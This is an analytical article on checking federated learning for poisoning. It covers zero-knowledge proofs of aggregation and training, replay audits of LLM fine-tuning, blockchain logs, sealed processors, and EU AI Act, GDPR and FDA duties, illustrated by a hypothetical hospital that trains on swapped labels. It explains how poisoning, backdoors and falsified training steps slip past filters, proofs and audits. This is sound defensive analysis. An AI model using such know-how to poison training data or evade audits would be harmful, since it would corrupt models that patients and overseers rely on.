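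The tests of the filter used 30 clients on FEMNIST and 20 on each of two other datasets, with six attacks, none of them a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average with the filter, compared with 2.8 for the coordinate-wise median and 4.1 for Krum. It fell by 1.8 points with an earlier method from the same researchers, which is impractical to prove, so restricting the filter to provable operations lowered accuracy by about one more point.

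On FEMNIST, the filter classified every client correctly under the mimic attack. No filter can distinguish an exact copy of an honest update from the original, so the copies in this test were probably not exact.

The server produced and checked its proofs within minutes on a laptop processor, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. The work for the two largest proofs grows with the number of parameters times the number of clients. The paper mentions about 1,000 clients and a million parameters only as an example of how to choose the numerical precision, not as a timed run.

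The hospitals' classifier has 25 million parameters, so at 29 bytes per parameter, the commitments alone would total about 0.7 GB per hospital per round. If each round's proofs took five minutes, 1,000 rounds would add about three and a half days. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that delays of minutes to hours may be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting the data takes much longer.

The zero-knowledge proofs hide the updates from outsiders and the other clients, but not from the server, and the paper leaves combining them with secure aggregation to future work. The filter also ignores the size of an update, so a huge update that points in the right direction would pass. The consortium would need a separate size limit, enforced for example by the proofs used in RoFL.

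### Proving that a client trained correctly

A client can also prove that its update came from real training. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof of training for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees. An honest party must be able to produce a valid proof. A party that produces one must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the model. And the proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments. In federated learning, Hospital E would prove a statement of this form:

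$$\text{there is a dataset } D \text{ such that}\quad c = \mathrm{Com}(D) \quad\text{and}\quad w' = \mathrm{Train}(w, D)$$

where $c$ is its published commitment, $w$ the model it received and $w'$ the model it trained.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its proof covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, and it replaces some functions with approximations that are easier to prove. The proof also covers the choice of batches, which matters because Thudi and colleagues showed that a party allowed to pick its own batches can imitate an update from other data.

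The reported proving time is 17 to 31 seconds per training step. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. A hospital that took ten local steps in each of 1,000 rounds would need 47 to 87 hours for proving, assuming its model took no longer to prove.

A proof of this kind would stop a client from inventing its update. In the example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the gradient is always 0 or 1, no client could claim a value of 50. The proof would also fix a weakness in the data checks described earlier, because Hospital E could run those checks on its correct records and then train on relabelled copies. If the check and the training both had to refer to the same commitment $c$, the hospital would have to use one dataset for both.

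But Hospital E could swap its labels first, commit to the relabelled dataset and train on it as instructed. The statement above would then be true and the proof valid. Hospital E would also pass checks that ignore labels, such as WAFFLE. Akgül and colleagues write that verifying the training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". Their system binds a dataset to a manifest of its sources, licences and preprocessing. This prevents later changes to the manifest but does not ensure that the manifest is accurate.

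### Rerunning part of the training

Proofs are slow because they hide the data. An auditor who is allowed to see the data can repeat some of the work instead. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a language model and wants to know whether the company did the training it charged for. The company publishes a hash of the record of every step and saves the full state of the training at regular intervals. After the company has committed to these records, the auditor picks steps at random, reruns the training from the nearest saved state and compares the results.

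If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor selects $s$ of them, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

If the auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% when there is one and 41% when there are ten. To improve these odds, the auditor first checks steps with unusual reported changes in the loss or the parameters. When the company had secretly raised the learning rate at some steps, an audit with a 90% chance of selecting one of them took 49% to 67% less time with this method. When the company had skipped updates instead, the false steps did not stand out and the audit took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues decided how much to check using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not have.

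The comparison has to be exact, because a tolerance for rounding errors would let a dishonest company make small changes undetected. All 2,100 steps replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters matched to the last bit. This required the same type of processor and the same software, with settings that force operations into a fixed order. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole recording system made training 13% to 50% slower, almost entirely because of those settings.

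The auditor sees the model, the saved states and the batches of training data. This may be acceptable for an ordinary contract, because the customer supplied the data. In a consortium, the auditor would have to see some of Hospital E's scans, perhaps on a machine inside the hospital. An auditor allowed to see the scans could also ask a radiologist to reread them, which would check the labels more directly.

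Replay would not help with the labels. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the company committed to before training. If every label was already wrong when Hospital E sealed its records, replaying every step would still find no mismatch.

### A shared record of each round

Replay can also be applied to the server. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) records each round on a blockchain, a log that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. The organiser first publishes the rules. Each client pays a deposit, trains, stores its update outside the blockchain and publishes the update's hash. The organiser then combines the updates and publishes the new model's hash.

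An auditor can later fetch the updates, rerun the stated rule and check whether the result has the published hash. If the organiser left out an update, the record shows it. Balla and Lalis describe this as weaker than a cryptographic proof of correct aggregation, because somebody has to rerun the rule and the false model may already be in use by then. The auditor must also be able to read the updates, which can reveal private data.

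In a test with 200 clients and 12 rounds, the system made 5,026 entries and stored 145 MiB of models and updates. Accuracy was the same as in ordinary federated learning because both used the same averaging. In separate tests with 50 clients, rounds still finished when half of the clients dropped out or sent unusable files. The 200-client test used a local blockchain and the 50-client tests used an in-memory simulation, so neither measured the delays or fees of a public blockchain.

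The deposit gives little protection against poisoning. A client gets the deposit back if its file is available and correctly formatted, and an update trained on swapped labels meets both conditions. Balla and Lalis say that malicious updates may still affect the model despite AuditFL. They designed it for open projects that anyone can join. Five hospitals that know each other could get most of the benefit by each keeping a copy of an ordinary log.

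### Sealed processors

As mentioned earlier, Gboard phones now upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and Google's servers train on the data inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Daly and colleagues describe how a phone can rely on this before it uploads anything:

1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in sealed hardware, and checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
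2. It checks that the log also contains an access policy, which includes the complete training program and hashes of the software that will run it.
3. It encrypts its data and ties them to that policy.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to sealed processors that run what the policy lists.

Outsiders can read the log, inspect the program and see how it adds the noise for differential privacy. Some settings and the processing of each user's data can stay secret, but the public program shows how it uses them. The keys expire after a fixed period, so the uploads should then become unreadable.

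The system works at scale, at least for models with up to 10 million parameters. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast as with the old model.

None of these steps checks for poisoning. Daly and colleagues describe guarantees about who can read the data and which program processes it, but they mention no test of whether an upload is genuine.

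However, the design does limit an attacker who has taken over a phone. In the old system, the phone computed its own update, so the attacker could falsify it. Now the server computes the update and the attacker can only falsify the data, which is usually a weaker attack. The attacker also gets fewer chances. Under the old system, the Japanese model described earlier used each contributing phone 2.3 times on average. The new system filled the same total number of places from 17.8 million uploads, using each about 1.1 times.

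Sealed hardware could also restore some of the checks that are lost in federated learning. A program inside it could search all clients' records together for duplicates and outliers. But the operator would have to publish the program, so an attacker might be able to read the checks before preparing an upload. Engineers also couldn't open the suspicious records to see what was wrong with them.

Hospitals often cannot send their scans to anyone, even encrypted. Intel's OpenFL, the library behind the FeTS brain-tumour federation, can instead run the training in sealed processors at the clients. According to Daly and colleagues, a sealed processor at the server checks which code each client ran before accepting its update. Hospital E could not then invent an update or skip a data filter in the approved code.

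Researchers have found weaknesses in current sealed processors, including side channels that can leak information about a computation. These weaknesses are a greater concern in OpenFL's arrangement because the suspected party has the machine in its own building.

### Correct training on false labels

The table applies each mechanism to three kinds of misconduct, assuming that the cryptography and the hardware work as intended.

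| Mechanism | The server ignores Hospital E | Hospital E invents its update | Hospital E trains correctly on swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks planted by clients | The mark vanishes, as in an honest average | No effect | No effect |
| Proof of the server's rule | Verifiers notice | The filter may exclude it | The filter may exclude it |
| Proof of training | No effect | The proof fails | The proof is valid |
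| Replay of training steps | No effect | An auditor may select a false step | Every step matches |
| Shared log | An auditor can notice | The organiser's rule may exclude it | The organiser's rule may exclude it |
| Sealed server, uploaded data | The operator could still withhold an upload | Impossible, since the server computes the update | The approved program trains on them |
| Sealed processors at clients | Depends on the server's program | The server rejects it | The approved program trains on them |

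In the last column, only the two mechanisms that include a filter on updates might stop Hospital E, and those filters have the same weaknesses as the detectors described earlier. The proofs, the replay and the hardware all correctly confirm that Hospital E did the agreed computation on the data it supplied, but they don't detect that the labels in that data are wrong.

Site 48 in the FeTS federation trained as instructed, but its tumour outlines were incorrect. A proof of training would still have been valid, and a sealed processor would have accepted the scans.

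More signatures would help only in part. A scanner could sign each image as it takes it, and a later proof could show that Hospital E had trained on genuine images. But the labels come from a person or an import script, so that proof would not show that they are correct. The consortium could also require a proof that every label agrees with a signed laboratory report, which would catch a script that swaps codes. The consortium would then have to trust the laboratory, and an image labelled "clear" often has no laboratory report because nobody took a sample.

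Someone therefore still has to check the labels against the patients, but commitments can make a small sample informative. Suppose Hospital E commits to each of its 2,000 labelled scans separately and proves that it trained on them. An inspector then picks 100 at random, and a radiologist rereads them inside the hospital. The hospital cannot correct its labels after it learns which scans were picked, and the other 1,900 remain private. By the same formula as for replay, if 5% of the labels are wrong, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 1% are wrong, as in a backdoor on a rare kind of scan, the chance is about 64%, and the inspector would do better to draw more scans from the groups she is worried about.

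## Who must answer for a federated model, and with what evidence?

The inspector who rereads Hospital E's scans needs the right to enter the hospital. Whether she has that right depends on who is responsible for the classifier and what the participants agreed to before training.

Suppose a university runs the server for the five hospitals, and a software company sells the finished classifier to a sixth hospital. There, the classifier misses a child's tumour because Hospital E's import script had swapped the labels on children's scans. Hospital E could have corrected the labels, but it never treated this child. The university chose the aggregation rule but never saw the labels. The company took no part in the training.

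The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the provider is the company, and the sixth hospital is a *deployer*, which must monitor the classifier in use and report risks to the company. The Act gives Hospital E no role of its own, but Hospital E is probably a supplier, because the Act's preamble lists model training as an example of what suppliers do. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, so Hospital E's duties to the company depend largely on the contract.

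The Act also exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market, so the university could train the classifier without keeping any of the records the company will later need. By then, staff at Hospital E may have replaced the script and forgotten what it did.

A patient's claim for compensation is simpler. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer is liable for harm from defective software even if it did nothing wrong. The child's parents would not have to prove which hospital supplied the bad labels. If the company failed to disclose relevant evidence as a court had ordered, the court would presume that the software was defective. The company would need to identify Hospital E only if it wanted to recover the money from the hospital.

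### What the AI Act requires

Articles 10, 12 and 15 cover only high-risk systems, which include a tumour classifier that needs outside certification as a medical device but not a phone keyboard. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so these articles would not cover a fraud-detection federation of banks.

None of the three articles applies yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

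**Article 10** concerns the training, validation and test data. The provider needs suitable practices for recording where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them, examining them for harmful biases, and identifying gaps. The data must be representative enough and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". That wording allows for honest mistakes, but a provider who never had anyone check the labels would struggle to argue that it had done its best.

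Under the preamble, the data-governance requirements still apply when a provider protects privacy by bringing algorithms to the data, as federated learning does. The preamble also lets providers use outside firms that offer certified checks of data governance and dataset integrity, so the company does not have to look at the scans itself. However, Article 74 entitles the authorities to full access to the training data where their work requires it, by remote connection if necessary. The company cannot grant access to scans it does not hold, so its contracts must require each hospital to grant it.

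Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. This mainly concerns the classifier in use. The article does not explicitly require a log of training rounds, and a provider could plausibly comply without keeping any client's update. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years. This has to describe the data's origin and the labelling procedure, which is less than a record of what each client contributed in each round.

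**Article 15** requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which is narrower than the term's meaning in federated learning. A falsified update from Hospital E does not clearly fit the Act's definition of either kind of poisoning. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but Hospital E has permission to take part. A saboteur on its staff would presumably count as unauthorised. A broken script involves no attacker and falls mainly under Article 10.

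### Who controls the personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Hospital E is a controller of its patients' scans. The university may be a joint controller if it helps decide what the hospitals train and why, even though it never receives a scan. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that joint controllers do not all need access to the data. By the same reasoning, a company that decides what its keyboard app learns from people's typing is a controller of that processing, although the messages stay on the phones.

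Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR requires Hospital E, as a controller, to keep personal data accurate. A training file that marks a child with a tumour as "clear" contains inaccurate data about that child.

It is less certain whether an update is personal data. *Aprendizaje federado* (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) is the Spanish edition of the TechDispatch cited earlier, which Spain's data protection authority wrote with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for EU institutions. It warns against assuming that either the updates or the finished model are anonymous, and calls for a technical and legal analysis. The keyboard update that reveals which words someone typed would probably not count as anonymous, but a sum of updates from thousands of phones might.

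The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The risk of someone extracting the training subjects' data from the model and the risk of someone obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to assess whether the developer processed the data lawfully.

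These answers affect what evidence a consortium can keep. If the updates are personal data, the archive that tracing tools need must have a legal basis, protection and a deletion date. The GDPR does not forbid such an archive, but a possible future need is a weak justification for keeping it indefinitely. The consortium would have a stronger justification if it named the errors it wants to investigate and stated how long they usually take to appear.

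### What the FDA expects

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and cleaned the training and test data, and how they established the reference standard (the answers counted as correct), including who labelled the data and their qualifications. The test data should be independent of the training data. The draft also lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions and delays when it applies for authorisation.

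A federated developer could collect most of this by sending each site a questionnaire, but a description of how labels were made does not establish that they are right. Site 48 in the FeTS federation could have truthfully written that software drew its tumour outlines and specialists corrected them, and the outlines were still wrong.

### Meeting the duties without seeing the data

An organiser can rely on the hospitals in three main ways. In an *attestation*, a site signs a statement about its data. A *contract* can require the site to keep records, report software changes and admit auditors. In a *local audit*, somebody inspects the site in person.

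| Duty | Can the organiser meet it without the data? | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Document origin and labelling (AI Act, FDA) | Largely | Attestations from each site, with samples of its procedures |
| Keep errors to a minimum (Article 10) | Only through the sites | Local audits that compare labels with scans or notes |
| Examine the data for bias (Article 10) | Partly | Counts and test results for each site and patient group |
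| Log the system's operation (Article 12) | Yes | The deployed software, with deployers keeping the logs they control |
| Counter poisoning (Article 15) | Partly | Robust aggregation, detection, access controls at each site |
| Assess whether updates are personal data (GDPR) | Largely | Attempts to extract data from test updates |
| Give authorities access to the data (Article 74) | No | A contract that obliges each site to provide it |

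Attestations take little effort and help establish who was responsible for what. They are nearly worthless for detecting Hospital E's faulty script or deliberate sabotage, because the hospital would sign in good faith and a saboteur would sign anyway. Contracts determine whether an investigation is possible, though they do not detect problems themselves. The GDPR gives a controller the right to audit a *processor*, a firm that handles data on its behalf, but no automatic right to audit another controller. Hospitals that each control their own patients' data therefore have to write audit rights into their agreement.

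With phones, none of this is practical. Nobody can ask 8.5 million people to attest to their typing, let alone visit them.

### The evidence each defence leaves behind

Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that developers should also compare defences by the evidence they preserve. Their survey, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, proposes six questions:

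- Can anyone inspect the events that matter for poisoning?
- Can suspicion attach to a record, a client, a round or the server?
- Can an outsider check that the combined update is right?
- Would later changes to the evidence show?
- Can an investigator reconstruct the incident afterwards?
- What does keeping the evidence cost?

The first two columns below follow the survey's comparison of five kinds of defence. The third applies it to Hospital E's swapped labels.

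| Defence | Evidence it leaves | What that evidence could establish about Hospital E |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Suspicion scores, groupings, rejected updates | Its updates were unusual |
| Tests on validation data | Test results, committee decisions, rejections | Its updates made the model worse, if the test includes enough children |
| Robust aggregation | A trace of the calculation, which updates the rule selected | Whether its updates counted |
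| Verifiable cryptography | Proofs, signed transcripts, verification logs | Everybody followed the protocol |
| Audit frameworks | Tamper-evident logs, signatures, records of origin | It sent a certain update in a certain round |

No row establishes that the labels were wrong. Mohammed and colleagues reach the related conclusion that audit tools complement robust defences but cannot replace them.

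The survey also rates each kind of defence from low to high under difficult conditions, but these ratings deserve less weight. They do not come from a common experiment, and the survey covers literature chosen by judgement, without formal quality scoring. For example, it rates verifiable cryptography "high" for non-IID data. The rule that a proof verifies may still exclude an honest specialist, as the cosine filter did in the earlier example, even though the proof is valid whatever the patients are like. The survey rates robust aggregation "medium" under secure aggregation, although Krum and the trimmed mean cannot run when the server sees only a sum.

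Misconduct by a client, misconduct by the server and collusion between them require different evidence. For example, a log that only the university keeps may help show misconduct by Hospital E, but not by the university. Mohammed and colleagues also want defences to produce records that an auditor can review without rerunning the whole training. They leave open which records auditors, regulators and investigators would find useful. This matters because most of the cryptographic evidence would mean little to a hospital's lawyer.

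### Does privacy law protect poisoners?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues describe a "privacy regulation paradox" in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), the medical review behind *Veneno digital*. They argue that privacy law can hinder the detection of poisoning. In one scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors and recite scripted symptoms. Software transcribes the visits into medical records, which later become training data. Each visit looks normal, so the pattern appears only in the kind of comparison across patients that privacy law restricts. The evidence needed to justify such a comparison may only come from making it.

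For federated learning, the review estimates that detecting poisoning at a hospital would take more than a year because the source of the harm is hard to trace. This is a projection from a hypothetical scenario, and no one has measured the actual detection time. Farhad Abtahi stressed in an interview with his university, Karolinska Institutet, that the team does not claim such attacks are happening (*AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, 2026).

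The legal argument is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. Abtahi and colleagues say that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. But the rule they cite concerns decisions about a person that a machine makes alone, and consent is only one of its exceptions. Searching records for signs of tampering need not lead to any decision about a patient. Abtahi and colleagues also concede that both the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, allow processing for security and health-care operations under certain conditions. They call the difficulties operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

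Legal hurdles remain. The review mentions legitimate interest as one legal ground, but public authorities cannot rely on it when carrying out their tasks, so a public hospital may need a different one. Health data also need a second justification. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has an exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it does not mention poisoning. A cautious hospital lawyer could easily advise against a lawful search.

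AEPD and EDPS say that federated learning improves accountability and auditability because each controller understands better how its data are processed. Mohammed and colleagues say that it makes auditing harder. Both can be right, because Hospital E knows exactly what happens to its own scans, but no one knows this for all five hospitals.

An auditor can supply some of this evidence by visiting each site and having a random sample of scans reread there. She would work under the hospital's authority and a duty of confidentiality, and only the number of disagreements with the recorded labels would leave the building. Because the organiser receives no scans, this avoids most of the conflict with data protection.

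The count would reveal a large number of wrong labels but not a small one. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement between radiologists at about 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels. At 4%, a sample of 300 correctly labelled scans would produce about 12 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If Hospital E's script had swapped the labels on 200 children's scans out of 2,000, the auditor should find about 40 disagreements, far too many to be chance. If a saboteur had swapped only 20 labels, she should find about 15 disagreements, which would look normal. She would do better to check whether the disagreements cluster in one patient group or all run in the same direction.

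Site visits would also miss the scripted patients. The label would match the notes because the patient lied to the doctor, and any one hospital might have too few of these visits to show a pattern. The review's complaint about cross-hospital comparison is a serious one for this kind of attack. But when the wrong labels are at one hospital, privacy law is a much smaller obstacle than an agreement that gives nobody the right to inspect the records.
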